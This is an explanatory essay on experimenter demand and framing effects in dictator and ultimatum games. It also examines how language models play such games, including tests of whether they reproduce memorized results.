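Even anonymous participants know that somebody is studying the result. In 2013 Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer published a dictator game in which some participants didn't know they were in an experiment. *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016) describes how an actor waited at a Las Vegas bus stop until a stranger arrived, then turned away to take a phone call. A second actor hurried past, said he was late for the airport and had no time to cash his casino chips, and gave the stranger $20 worth. In a second condition he added that the stranger could "split it with that guy however you want". In a third, the researchers openly recruited people at the same bus stops for an experiment with the same chips.

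None of the 60 people in the two staged conditions gave away any chips, while most of those in the announced experiment did. Kurzban says that if this comparison measures how much dictator giving is due to people knowing they are in an experiment, the answer is "all of it", but he warns against making too much of one study.

The warning is justified because the conditions differed in more than what people knew. In the announced experiment, participants received one envelope marked "KEEP" and another marked "GIVE", according to a passage quoted in the discussion thread *Are all dictator game results artifacts*. At the bus stop, sharing meant approaching a stranger who had been on the phone. A reader at Decision Science News objected that laboratory dictators divide money with a partner who has also turned up for the study, whereas the man at the bus stop was just a bystander. The result shows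 that people don't generally share windfalls with whoever is standing nearby, but they might still give money to someone with a recognised claim to it.

In Stoop's (2012) *From the Lab to the Field*, the other person had such a claim. Stoop put transparent envelopes through 40 letterboxes in the Dutch city of Tilburg, as if they had been misdelivered. Each contained two €5 notes and a card thanking a university volunteer, whose address was on the front of the envelope. About half the households returned the envelope. Stoop also gave such envelopes to 40 students in a laboratory, 40 citizens in a laboratory and 40 citizens who read the instructions at home. They all knew they were in an experiment, and their return rates did not differ significantly from those of the unsuspecting households.

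Stoop's samples were too small to support his interpretation that scrutiny has no effect on giving. He calculates that detecting differences of the size he saw would have required 1,296 people per group. The money also belonged to someone else, so returning it may reflect a rule against keeping other people's post. But half of the households went to the trouble of returning €10 when, as far as they knew, nobody was watching.

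### How strong the experimenter's wishes are

Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth took a more direct approach in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018) by telling participants what the researchers hoped for. One group read that the researchers expected people given these instructions to do more of something, such as giving, than they normally would. Another group read that the researchers expected them to do less. If these hints are at least as strong as the cues in the ordinary experiment, average behaviour without experimenter demand must lie between the two groups' averages.

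Across eleven standard tasks, including the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, the gap between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. Stronger wording, which told participants that they would be doing the researchers a favour, widened it to about 0.6. Ordinary instructions are not this explicit, so a wish to please the experimenter probably explains a modest part of behaviour in these games.

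This is hard to reconcile with Bardsley's view that giving is an artefact of demand, if demand means pleasing the experimenter. List's taking options changed behaviour much more than a plain hint does. Both findings make sense if dictators infer from the available options what would be decent in this situation, and care much more about that than about what the researchers would like.

### What the game reminds people of

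Participants may get their idea of what is decent from similar situations in everyday life. Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, asked 600 people in the United States which everyday situation each game reminded them of. They answered in their own words, and three assistants sorted the answers into categories such as charity, tipping, parenting and sharing with friends. Only about 1% could not think of a situation.

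The answers varied so much that two people had an 84% chance of placing the dictator game in different categories. One person thought of giving money to a beggar. Another thought of tipping a waiter, which is optional but seems unfair to skip, and reasoned that keeping everything would likewise be greedy. About 11% named a situation that involved no other person. These associations correlated with how people played and depended on whether the dictator game or the trust game came first.

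Detemple asked about the associations after people had made their choices, so some may be justifications that came to mind later. He chose this order because people in a pilot who answered the question before choosing behaved more generously. Just thinking about an everyday parallel seems to lead people to apply its norms in the game.

If participants borrow norms from different situations, their giving in a game may not predict how generous they are elsewhere. Gurven and Winking's *Collective Action in Action* studied the Tsimane, who live by foraging and small-scale farming in lowland Bolivia. It found no robust correlation between giving in economic games and how people shared food, worked together or contributed to a feast.

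### The same designs with a language model

A typical model prompt, such as the one Wang and colleagues used, lets the dictator give but not take. This matches List's first version, so a fair offer is open to the same doubt. Researchers can adapt most of the human designs as text prompts, but a model's answers need different controls.

List's taking options carry over best to language models because the explanations predict different amounts. In all his versions with unearned money, the dictator has $10, the recipient has $5, and a gift of $2.50 makes them equal. A model with a preference for equal payoffs should give $2.50 whether or not it can take. A model that picks the middle of the range would give $2.50 when it can only give, $2 when it can also take $1, and nothing when it can take $5. Such a model would appear to follow the human norm when it can take $5 but not when it can take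 $1, since most of List's dictators gave nothing in both cases. A researcher would also need to change the amounts and the story, because a model might have memorized List's results.

Adding a taking option also lengthens the list of choices, and Wang and colleagues found that merely presenting choices as a list can shift a model's answers. A sensible control would add another giving option instead. The most useful measure is the share of runs in which the model gives, because an assistant may refuse to take money simply because taking looks like theft.

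The exit option needs the private version as a control, as it did with people. A model might accept any alternative that a user suggests. If it left equally often when the recipient would never hear of the game, we could learn nothing about expectations from its exits. A model that left only the ordinary version would be giving up a dollar of the total to keep the recipient uninformed, which no preference over payoffs explains. The $1 price is imaginary for a model, although Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024), in *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games*, found that people dividing £1 gave similar amounts on average whether or not the money was real. Offering the exit at the outset in some runs would also help, because a model that has already stated a division may repeat it to stay consistent.

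If a model can choose whether to see the recipient's payoffs, asking to see them would be only weak evidence that it cares about the recipient. Developers train assistants to be thorough, so the model may ask for any missing information. But if a model chose the equal split when the payoffs were visible, and declined to see them for free and took the larger payoff when they were hidden, that would be strong evidence against a stable concern for the recipient.

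Anonymity is harder to reproduce with a model. Hoffman's dictators could see that nobody could trace their envelopes, but a model has only a sentence in the prompt to go on, and the researcher reads every answer. A closer counterpart to the Las Vegas experiment would be a division of money that comes up during ordinary work, with nothing to suggest a test.

Explicit demand is the easiest manipulation to copy but the hardest to interpret. If participants are told that the researchers hope for smaller gifts, a person hears a hint, but a model may treat it as an instruction. If the hint cut a model's gift from $50 to $10, the bounds would be too wide to explain why it gave $50 without the hint. If the model gave $50 under both this hint and the opposite one, a wish to please the researcher would be an unlikely explanation, but the model might be ignoring the prompt. A researcher could check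 this by repeating both hints in a game where each dollar given becomes $3 for the recipient and seeing whether the gift changes.

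## Memorized results and how to test for them

When a model offers half, researchers often suspect "memorization", but they use the word for several different things.

### Four meanings of memorization

Contamination means that the training data contains test material. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), a study of leaked test questions in software engineering, distinguishes exact leakage, where the training data contains a test item word for word, from semantic leakage, where it contains an item with the same meaning. If semantic leakage counts, almost any dictator game prompt is contaminated. But this doesn't show what the model learned from the text or whether it uses what it learned.

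| Meaning | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting a text | The model reproduces an experiment's instructions | Ask for the instructions |
| Knowing a finding | It can state that dictators give about 28% | Ask what people usually do |
| Recognizing a game | It names the dictator game when shown the rules | Show the rules and ask |
| Choosing from memory | It gives $50 because of a result it has read | Alter the game so that the published result and the payoffs favour different choices |

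According to the memorized-result explanation, the model chooses how much to give from memory, so it would give a different amount if it had read different results. The other three are abilities, and a model can have all of them without using them when it plays. For example, an economist who knows that dictators give 28% on average can still give half for unrelated reasons.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found this gap between knowledge and choice by giving models a text version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In the original, participants judged the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and about a third of participants went along with them. When the prompt presented the text version as a routine group task, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, never conformed. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the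 model conformed in 83.3% of trials, so it could evidently produce the textbook result.

The name may have worked as an instruction to conform, and Bose suggests checking this by giving the task a wrong label. But naming a famous finding doesn't always produce it. People tend to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. This "sunk cost" effect is at least as well known as Asch's, yet the same model showed practically no sign of it, whether or not the prompt named it. These are not bargaining games, however, and most of the results come from one model.

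A model that can't name the game may still be choosing from memory if the prompt resembles a familiar passage closely enough to bring out the usual number.

Anyone testing for memorization also needs to specify in advance which text the model is drawing on, because different texts would lead to different gifts. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) proposes that in well-known games models retrieve the textbook solution for a rational player rather than the average human choice. In the dictator game, that solution is to keep everything, but Teo's review of earlier studies finds that models divide money more equally than people do. If popular accounts of fair play also count as a possible source, memorization could explain gifts of $0, $28 and $50.

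### The data leakage dispute

The best-known argument about memorization in these experiments is about the naming game. Two players at a time each pick a name from a list, and both earn points if the names match. Nobody sees the whole group, yet groups of people gradually settle on one name. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery and two colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that groups of language models do the same, and described this as the spontaneous emergence of a convention.

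Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that models would produce the same results whether they adapted to their partners or reproduced what their training data said about coordination games. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any known theory, what the best move was after the players' choices matched, and how the game would end. Most models identified the setup as a coordination game and the best move as repeating a successful choice, but fewer could predict how the game would end.

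Barrie and Törnberg doubt that new labels would help test for memorization, because a model can still recognize the game's structure. They would be more convinced by a completely new game, but they point out that researchers would then need a new theory of how people behave in it.

Their argument shows that agreement on a name is not enough to rule out memory. But their questions test knowledge and recognition. Asking a model whether a game reminds it of a theory prompts it to look for one, which it might not do while playing.

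Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) make the same point about recognition in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, but admit that it is hard to test conclusively. Their best argument is that the strategy the models recalled would not have produced the result. The models treated the game as having a single opponent, and the strategy they gave was to stick with the first name that worked. If every pair in a large group did that, different pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree.

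They also point to runs in which a few agents always used a rival name and everyone else eventually adopted it. Models that were sticking to an established name would not have switched. Human experiments have produced the same result, so the models' training data may have described it, but a model that assumes it has one opponent is unlikely to apply a finding about groups.

This defence is less useful for fair offers, because the bargaining literature reports many typical offers, while no published result determines which of several equivalent names a group should choose. In a footnote, Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that memorization may make it impossible to test models with the ultimatum game at all. In informal trials in early 2024, most models' explanations cited the literature as the basis for their choices, although such explanations may be wrong.

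A later experiment by Bin Tareaf found a third explanation for agreement in the naming game. Much of the instant agreement came from the layout of the prompt, which listed the names in the same order for every agent. In groups of 24 agents, six of the twelve models tested reached agreement as early as the scoring rule could detect it. In the five groups with complete records, both agents in each of the first twenty pairs chose the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf initially took this for retrieval of a known result. When each agent got its own random order, those five groups needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree instead of 50, though they still settled on the same name as before.

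### A less familiar game

Researchers can reduce the role of memory by choosing a game that is less familiar to models. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the 11–20 money request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

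Asking for 20 is safe. If you expect the other player to ask for 20, your best request is 19, which earns 39. If you expect 19, your best request is 18, and so on. The choice indicates how many steps ahead a player thinks. The most common human choice is 17, three steps down from 20.

Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models in early 2024. All the more advanced models except GPT-3.5 mostly chose 19 or 20. Other researchers had found that models matched or exceeded humans' depth of reasoning in the beauty contest, an older game that tests the same skill by asking players to guess a fraction of the average guess.

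To see whether memory could explain the contrast, Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to reproduce the instructions for both games. The models succeeded 75% to 100% of the time for the beauty contest, but at most 2.9% of the time (Claude 3 Sonnet) for the 11–20 game.

We would expect this pattern if models played the beauty contest from memory, but comparing two games gives only weak evidence. The models also got the rules of the newer game wrong. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, reasoned as if asking for one shekel more than the opponent earned the bonus. A model that can't recite the instructions may still have learned that people tend to choose 17.

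Gao and colleagues also gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to Arad and Rubinstein's article, which moved their choices towards the human pattern but left them significantly different from it. Only further training, on the participants' published choices and reasons, made a model's answers statistically indistinguishable from theirs, and the model in that case was GPT-4o. So training on published data can determine a model's choices, while access to the same data may not be enough. But this training rewarded the model for giving those answers, which is more direct than including text about them among billions of other pages of training data.

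Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, found a practical way to meet Barrie and Törnberg's demand for new games. They combined variations on the 11–20 game, such as different ranges of numbers and different bonuses, into 883,320 games. Nearly all of these are games that no model can have read about. They then drew 1,500 of the games at random and had 4,500 people each play one. Because this gave them new human data, they didn't need a new theory of human behaviour.

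They wanted to predict human play, and GPT-4o did so better with instructions based on a theory of strategic reasoning than without them. Researchers could build a similar collection of division games by varying the sum, the starting amounts, how much a gift is worth to the recipient, and whether the player can take as well as give. A model could not have memorized the average gift in each game. It could still apply a remembered rule such as "give half", so the collection would need many games in which that rule and concern for the recipient lead to different choices.

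### When rejecting an offer pays

Bin Tareaf's August 2026 study tests more directly whether models choose from memory. It introduces SILICA, a set of five games, each in four versions: the standard game, a retelling with the same payoffs, a retelling with different numbers, and a variant with payoffs changed so that the published behaviour no longer pays. In the changed ultimatum game, the players have 100 points to divide, and a responder who rejects an offer gets 40.

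The twelve open-weight models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The largest, Qwen3-32B, has 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Bin Tareaf also switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, so most of the results come from models answering without extended reasoning. The results don't show how the strongest current models behave.

In separate sessions, Bin Tareaf gave each model the instructions and asked whether it could name the experiment. Recognition did not predict any of the measures of behaviour. This counts against treating recognition as proof of memorized play, but with only twelve very different models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A stronger test would compare runs in which a model recognizes the game with runs in which the same model does not.

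In the changed ultimatum game, Bin Tareaf assumes that a responder that repeats memorized human behaviour rejects offers below about 30, while one that maximizes its own points rejects offers below 40. The two differ only for offers between 30 and 40. Each model played against itself, and seven of the nine never made an offer in that range, so Bin Tareaf presented every responder with fixed offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50, twenty times each, under both payoff rules.

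The table shows what happened to each model's threshold, meaning the highest offer that it regularly rejected, when rejection began to pay 40 points.

| Change in the threshold | Models |
|---|---|
| Ends where the payoffs require, at 37 | R1-Distill |
| Rises | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Falls | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral 7B (50 to 45) |
| Stays the same | Three models |
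| Appears for the first time, at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| No threshold under the new payoffs | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3 mini, Llama 3.1 8B |

R1-Distill rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. It was the only model in the group trained to reason at length before answering. Bin Tareaf counts Qwen2.5-7B as having shifted only partially, but that seems harsh, because accepting and rejecting an offer of 40 pay the same, so a threshold of 40 costs the responder nothing.

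Bin Tareaf also scored how often each model made the more profitable choice. The median score was 0.61, which doesn't show that the models considered the payoffs even partly, because a model that rejected every offer would be right about six of the nine and score at least 0.67. The thresholds are much more informative because they distinguish a model that weighs each offer from one that always gives the same answer.

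According to Bin Tareaf, only a threshold that moves with the incentive is evidence of anything like a preference over outcomes. R1-Distill's threshold does move, but it suggests a selfish preference. The model turned down 37 points to get 40, even though the proposer would have received 63 if the model had accepted.

### A remembered threshold or a little concern

Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3-32B the clearest case of memorization. The model had no threshold in the standard game. When rejecting an offer earned 40 points, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Bin Tareaf interprets this as the model reproducing the human threshold of roughly a third in a game where that threshold no longer makes sense.

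A responder with a little concern for the proposer could make exactly the same choices. Suppose it values each of the proposer's points at *w* of its own, and that rejection leaves the proposer with nothing. Accepting an offer of *x* is then worth *x* + *w*(100 − *x*), and rejecting is worth 40. It should accept whenever

*w* > (40 − *x*) / (100 − *x*)

| Offer | Accepting is better if *w* is above |
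|---|---|
| 25 | 0.200 |
| 30 | 0.143 |
| 33 | 0.104 |
| 37 | 0.048 |

Any value of *w* from 0.105 to 0.142 therefore produces Qwen3-32B's pattern. At 0.12, accepting 33 is worth about 41 and accepting 30 is worth 38.4, so the responder takes the first offer and rejects the second. R1-Distill regularly rejected 37, so by the same calculation its *w* must be below 0.048.

The result in the standard game fits this reading too, because a responder with any positive *w* accepts every offer there and has no threshold. A responder that remembered the human threshold should have applied it above all in the standard game, which is the one the literature describes. But "no threshold" can also describe erratic answers, as it does for Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.1 8B under the new payoffs, so the concern reading holds only if Qwen3-32B accepted low offers consistently.

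There may also be no sharp human threshold for a model to remember. Teo says people often reject offers below roughly 30%. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes experiments with farmers and students in which nobody accepted an offer of zero and about 90% accepted an offer of 40%. But popular summaries may reduce such data to "people reject less than 30%", and a model could have learned that rule.

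The concern reading depends heavily on what the proposer gets after a rejection, but the main text of Bin Tareaf's article specifies only the responder's 40 points. If the proposer also received 40, *w* would have to lie between about 0.26 and 0.33. If the proposer received the other 60, the total would be 100 whether the responder accepted or rejected, so a responder would accept 33 only if it cared about the proposer's points at least as much as its own. Such a responder would have no reason to reject 30.

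A dislike of inequality does not explain the choices even if the proposer gets nothing. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting 33 leaves the responder 34 points behind, and rejecting it leaves the responder 40 points ahead. Accepting is better only if

33 − 34α ≥ 40 − 40β

Since α (for being behind) is at least as large as β (for being ahead), this requires a β above 1.16, outside the range Fehr and Schmidt allow. The responder would have to want the proposer to have points even when the proposer already had more.

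Qwen3-32B's behaviour in other games gives mixed support to a *w* of about 0.12. In SILICA's public goods game, four players choose how many points to put into a shared fund, and each point returns 0.4 points to every player. A player who contributes one point therefore loses 0.6 points and gives the other three a total of 1.2. With this *w*, that gain to others is worth only 0.14 points to the contributor, so the player should contribute nothing. Qwen3-32B contributed 15% of its points in the first round and nothing by the last, but a purely selfish player would also contribute nothing.

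It offered 49 on average as the proposer in the ultimatum game. A proposer who cared so little about the other player would offer that much only to avoid rejection, or because of a norm or habit of splitting equally.

Qwen3-32B's play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma looks more like memory. In the standard game, each player earns more in any single round by defecting, or betraying the other, and people tend to defect more in the final round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always paid more. Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. A selfish player had no reason to defect, and neither did one who cared about the other player, unless defecting helped that other player. The most likely explanation is that the model was reproducing the familiar ending of the game. Three of the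 ten models with usable data showed this final-round defection.

So Qwen3-32B may well play from memory in one game, but its ultimatum threshold is not good evidence that it does so there. A simple extension of the experiment could help to settle the question. If the proposer gets nothing after a rejection and rejecting pays the responder *s* points, a responder with concern *w* switches from rejecting to accepting at

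*x* = (*s* − 100*w*) / (1 − *w*)

With a *w* of 0.12, the switch point is about 9 when rejection pays 20, about 32 when it pays 40, and about 55 when it pays 60. A threshold memorized from human results would stay near 30 in all three cases.

### Tests on more capable models

The 2026 studies of more capable models bear on this question but don't answer it for fair offers. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested models in three tiers, up to the frontier, on reworded versions of tic-tac-toe, Nim and Connect Four. Summaries of the models' reasoning often named the original game when the rewording was light, and much less often when it was heavy. Performance stayed largely the same across the rewordings. The summaries give only a lower bound on how often the models recognized the games, since a model can recognize a game without naming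 it. These games also have winning moves that a capable model can work out from the rules, whereas the rules of the dictator game don't determine how much to give.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 in the prisoner's dilemma. It compared cooperation rates under different wordings of the instructions, formats for the player's persona and ways of presenting past rounds. Such comparisons can show that a choice depends on the presentation, but a stable choice could still come from memory, because a model that recognizes the game every time could recall the same answer.

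Another approach is to change the payoffs so often that no memorized answer fits. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trained models on games with newly drawn payoffs at every step, so they had to learn to compute solutions. Some of the trained models then gave nearly the same solution when the researchers reordered the options or added a constant to all the payoffs, as a real calculation should.

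Random amounts would be a weaker test for memory in a dictator game, because a model can apply a memorized even split to $73.18 as easily as to $100. Bin Tareaf's fixed offers would be more useful with a frontier model, especially if researchers varied how many points both the responder and the proposer get after a rejection. Changing the proposer's points would not affect the lowest offer a selfish responder accepts, but a responder who cared about the proposer would reject more offers when the proposer kept more points after a rejection.

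## Disguised games with the same payoffs

Researchers can also look for memorized play by keeping a game's payoffs and changing its story. Suppose a traveller comes home from Japan with yen worth $100 and sells them to a friend for $70. The traveller ends up with $70 and the friend is $30 better off, just as if the traveller had given away $30 in a $100 dictator game. If a model gives half in the dictator game but sells the yen at full price, something other than the payoffs must have affected its choice.

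*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) calls a new description of a game payoff-equivalent if its options match the original options one to one and every combination of choices pays each player the same as before. Dong and colleagues write a description as a pair (*x*, *z*), where *x* contains everything that affects the payoffs and *z* contains the rest, such as names, setting and tone. If each *x* has a single best choice, a player who cares only about who gets what must make that choice under every *z*. If several choices are equally good, the player's choice can vary with *z*. For example, a dictator who is indifferent between all gifts up to half could give $10 in one story and $40 in another.

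Making the same choice however a game is described doesn't show that a model cares about others, because a purely selfish player would also choose consistently, as would a model that always answers "half".

### The dictator game as a currency trade

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) retold the dictator game as several everyday transactions. They tested ten models that anyone can download: three from Mistral, three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, Google's Gemma 3, AllenAI's OLMo 2, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. All but the two Llama models are fairly small, with between 7 and 27 billion parameters.

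The plain dictator game used here lets the recipient reject the offer, but the dictator then keeps everything, so a selfish dictator still offers nothing. The table compares this game with the most technical disguise.

| | Plain game | Currency trade |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Players A and B must divide $1,000,000 | A trader holds currency worth $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer |
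| Choice | The share *p* to offer B | The discount *p* to offer the buyer |
| If the other side accepts | A gets 1 − *p* of the money and B gets *p* | The trader gets (1 − *p*) × $100,000 and the buyer gets the currency |
| If the other side refuses | A keeps everything | The trader sells at the market price and gets $100,000 |

With a discount of 30%, the buyer pays $70,000 for currency worth $100,000 and so gains $30,000. Apart from the size of the sum, the payoffs are the same as in the plain game, but a model may not read the prompt that way. The plain prompt states what Player B receives, whereas the trading prompt gives only the trader's proceeds, so a model has to work out that the discount is the buyer's gain. The trading prompt also mentions offering "a portion" of the position before describing a sale of all of it, and it allows one offer per trading period, which hints at future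 dealings.

In another disguise, the user has brought yen back from Japan and can sell them at a discount to a best friend or an acquaintance who is moving there. In a third, a landlord decides how much to cut a tenant's rent. The table shows the average share that five models gave away when the prompt didn't ask for reasons. The figures come from Cook and colleagues' regressions. They leave out the effect of the sum at stake, but that effect was small in the plain game.

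| Model | Plain game, first person | Currency exchange, first person | Yen sold to an acquaintance | Landlord's rent cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 51% | 15% | 39% | 22% |
| Phi 4 | 54% | 37% | 53% | 16% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 31% | 16% | 23% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34% | 24% | 13% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Models that had been generous made lower offers under most of the disguises. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions, and models made the selfish choice most often in the trade with the institutional buyer.

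OLMo 2's choices, for example, are hard to reconcile with a stable preference. Cook and colleagues used its choices in the plain game to estimate how much it disliked having more than the other player. The estimate (β in Fehr and Schmidt's notation) was about 3.7, far above the 0.5 needed for an equal split. If that preference were stable, OLMo 2 should also have split equally in the currency exchange, but it gave away 15%.

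After reading the models' reasoning, Cook and colleagues suggest that the disguises work partly by making models less likely to draw on knowledge of bargaining experiments. In the plain game, for example, Phi 4's reasoning for offering 40% was that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is a reason to be generous in the ultimatum game, but in this game Phi 4 would have lost nothing if its offer had been rejected.

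Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison. The trading prompts ask what the trader should do, and some models already offer much less in the plain game when asked for advice. Llama 4 Scout offered about 45% as Player A but only 1% when asked to help Player A get as many points as possible, so its offer of nothing in the currency trade may have little to do with the disguise. OLMo 2 offered about half whether playing or advising, so this objection doesn't apply to it. Cook and colleagues also say they found their disguises through substantial trial and error. If they kept the ones that lowered offers, a typical disguise would lower them less.

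### Forty descriptions of each game

Dong and colleagues used 40 descriptions of each of seven tasks, which reduced the risk of relying on a few chosen stories. ChatGPT wrote most of the descriptions. In one version of the dictator game, the money is a surprise performance bonus, and in another it is left over from a research project and the player may keep it. The recipient is always an anonymous, randomly assigned "Recipient #27", and the sum ranges from $250 to $2,000. Four models played all seven tasks: GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

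To measure how well behaviour transfers between descriptions of a game, Dong and colleagues fitted one straight line to the model's choices under a set of descriptions and a second to its choices under a description left out of that set. In the dictator game, each line predicts the gift only from the sum available. They then compared the two lines' predictions for further choices under the left-out description. If the model responds only to payoffs, the predictions should match. If it usually gives half but gives a fifth when the left-out description is about leftover research money, the first line predicts a gift of $500 from $1,000 and the second predicts $200.

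Dong and colleagues summarize the disagreement as a total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions that never overlap. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one set assigns 70% to a large gift and 30% to a small one, and the other assigns 20% and 80%, the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. They apply it to pairs made up of the predicted choice and the actual choice.

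| Task | Average distance | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 0.525 | Hundreds or more |
| Trust game | 0.525 | Hundreds or more |
| Ultimatum game | 0.480 | Hundreds or more |
| Public goods game | 0.464 | Hundreds or more |
| Beauty contest | about 0.20 | At most 51 |
| Two-by-two games | about 0.20 | 2 |
| Choice between lotteries | 0.052 | 2 |

Dong and colleagues point out that behaviour transfers worst in games that evoke fairness, cooperation and reciprocity. Learned norms would produce this pattern, because what counts as a proper gift depends on the story, while hardly any norms cover the choice between two lotteries.

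But part of the pattern probably comes from the measure. Dong and colleagues sort the predictions into 20 bins but count every exact dollar amount as a separate choice. Suppose a model gives exactly half under the description set aside and $20 more than half under all the others. Half ranges from $125 to $1,000, so each bin is about $44 wide, and a $20 shift moves about 46% of the predictions into a different bin. Because almost every choice is a different dollar amount, these moves don't cancel out, and the distance is about 0.46 even though the average gift changes by less than 4%. When there are only two possible answers, as in the lottery task, predictions that leave a bin are largely replaced by others with the same answer, so a similar shift barely changes the distance.

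The effect looks smaller on a more familiar measure, the typical prediction error. Averaged over all the tasks, this error was about 3% larger for the transferred line when models answered directly, and about 1% larger when they reasoned first. Lotteries still had the best results, but the results for two-by-two games were almost as bad as those for the trust game. Which description a model had read also explained an extra 7.6% of the variation in direct answers. The descriptions did affect choices, but a distance of 0.525 does not mean that half of the gifts changed.

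These descriptions also hide the game less thoroughly than a currency trade does. A prompt about transferring any portion of a sum to an anonymous Recipient #27 still reads much like a dictator experiment, so the differences between descriptions probably have little to do with whether the model recognizes the game. They could partly reflect a sense of entitlement, since a performance bonus is a reward for work, while money left over from a project is closer to a windfall. In Cherry and colleagues' anonymous experiment, nearly all the human dictators kept what they had earned.

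### What a change in behaviour proves

If a model chooses differently in two stories with the same payoffs, by more than chance variation, a simple preference about who gets what can't explain its choices. Identifying what caused the change is much harder.

The currency trade makes the dictator game less recognizable, but it also replaces the recipient with a financial institution. Few people think a trader should share money with such a buyer, and the buyer has no evident need for it, so even a generous person would offer no discount. Memory, norms and concern for people in need can therefore all explain why a model that usually gives half would give nothing here.

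Cook and colleagues deliberately wrote stories with increasing social distance between the two sides, because experiments with people had found that distance reduces generosity. The fall in offers is what they would expect from human players who do care about others. But they compared the models with people only in the plain game, so we can't tell whether people would cut their offers by more or less than the models did.

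Selling yen to an acquaintance is a better test of concern for the recipient, because the user knows the buyer. Changing the buyer to a best friend altered the average offer by no more than about two percentage points in any of the five models, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Someone who cared about the buyer would presumably give a best friend the better deal, and ordinary norms would also favor the friend. At least in this story, the similarity of the offers to both buyers is better evidence against concern for the recipient than the low offers are.

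Phi 4 is an exception to the general fall in giving, since it gave away 53% of the yen's value, almost exactly what it gave in the plain game. There is no familiar norm of selling currency to an acquaintance at half price, so this looks like either a strong preference for equal gains or a habit of answering near the middle. Its rent cut of 16% doesn't fit either explanation well.

Gemma 3 moved in the opposite direction. It gave nothing in the plain game, explaining this as rational self-interest, but recommended a rent cut of about 13% in the rental story. The plain game may have cued the textbook solution, and the rental story what landlords do to keep good tenants. Because the new story has its own associations, we shouldn't assume that disguising a game removes learned fairness and reveals a selfish model.

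Changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour even when they affect neither the norm nor the recipient. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order in which a prisoner's dilemma prompt listed the two actions, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40. Such large effects were unusual, however. Across his repeated games, changes that only presented the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content, such as moral labels for the actions or a self-interested character for the player, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. Researchers need several retellings of each story because a single disguised prompt can't show whether the model responded to the story or to incidental wording.

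### Friends, rivals and business partners

Experiments on cooperation provide better evidence about norms because some change the relationship between the players while still showing the payoffs. In 2024, Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari gave three older models four games, presented either as a meeting between chief executives or as a conversation between friends. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reconstructed the cooperation rates from the published charts, so the GPT-4 figures below are approximate.

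| Game | When cooperating pays | Business | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Never | 0% | 99% |
| Snowdrift | Only if the other player defects | 0% | 99% |
| Stag hunt | Only if the other player cooperates | 82% | 100% |
| Prisoner's delight | Always | 100% | 100% |

In the business story, GPT-4 cooperated when doing so could be to its advantage, except in the snowdrift game. In the friends story, it cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs. Memory probably doesn't explain the difference, because both versions stated the payoffs, giving the model a similar chance to recognize the game. A norm of cooperating with friends would explain it well, and so would greater concern for a friend than for a business rival. But the story also described the friends as seeking a compromise, which GPT-4 may have taken as an instruction.

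Friendship greatly changed GPT-4's play here, but it made almost no difference to the yen discounts that Cook and colleagues observed. The two experiments used different models and different wording. In the yen story, both buyers were personal contacts, and neither was there to reach a compromise.

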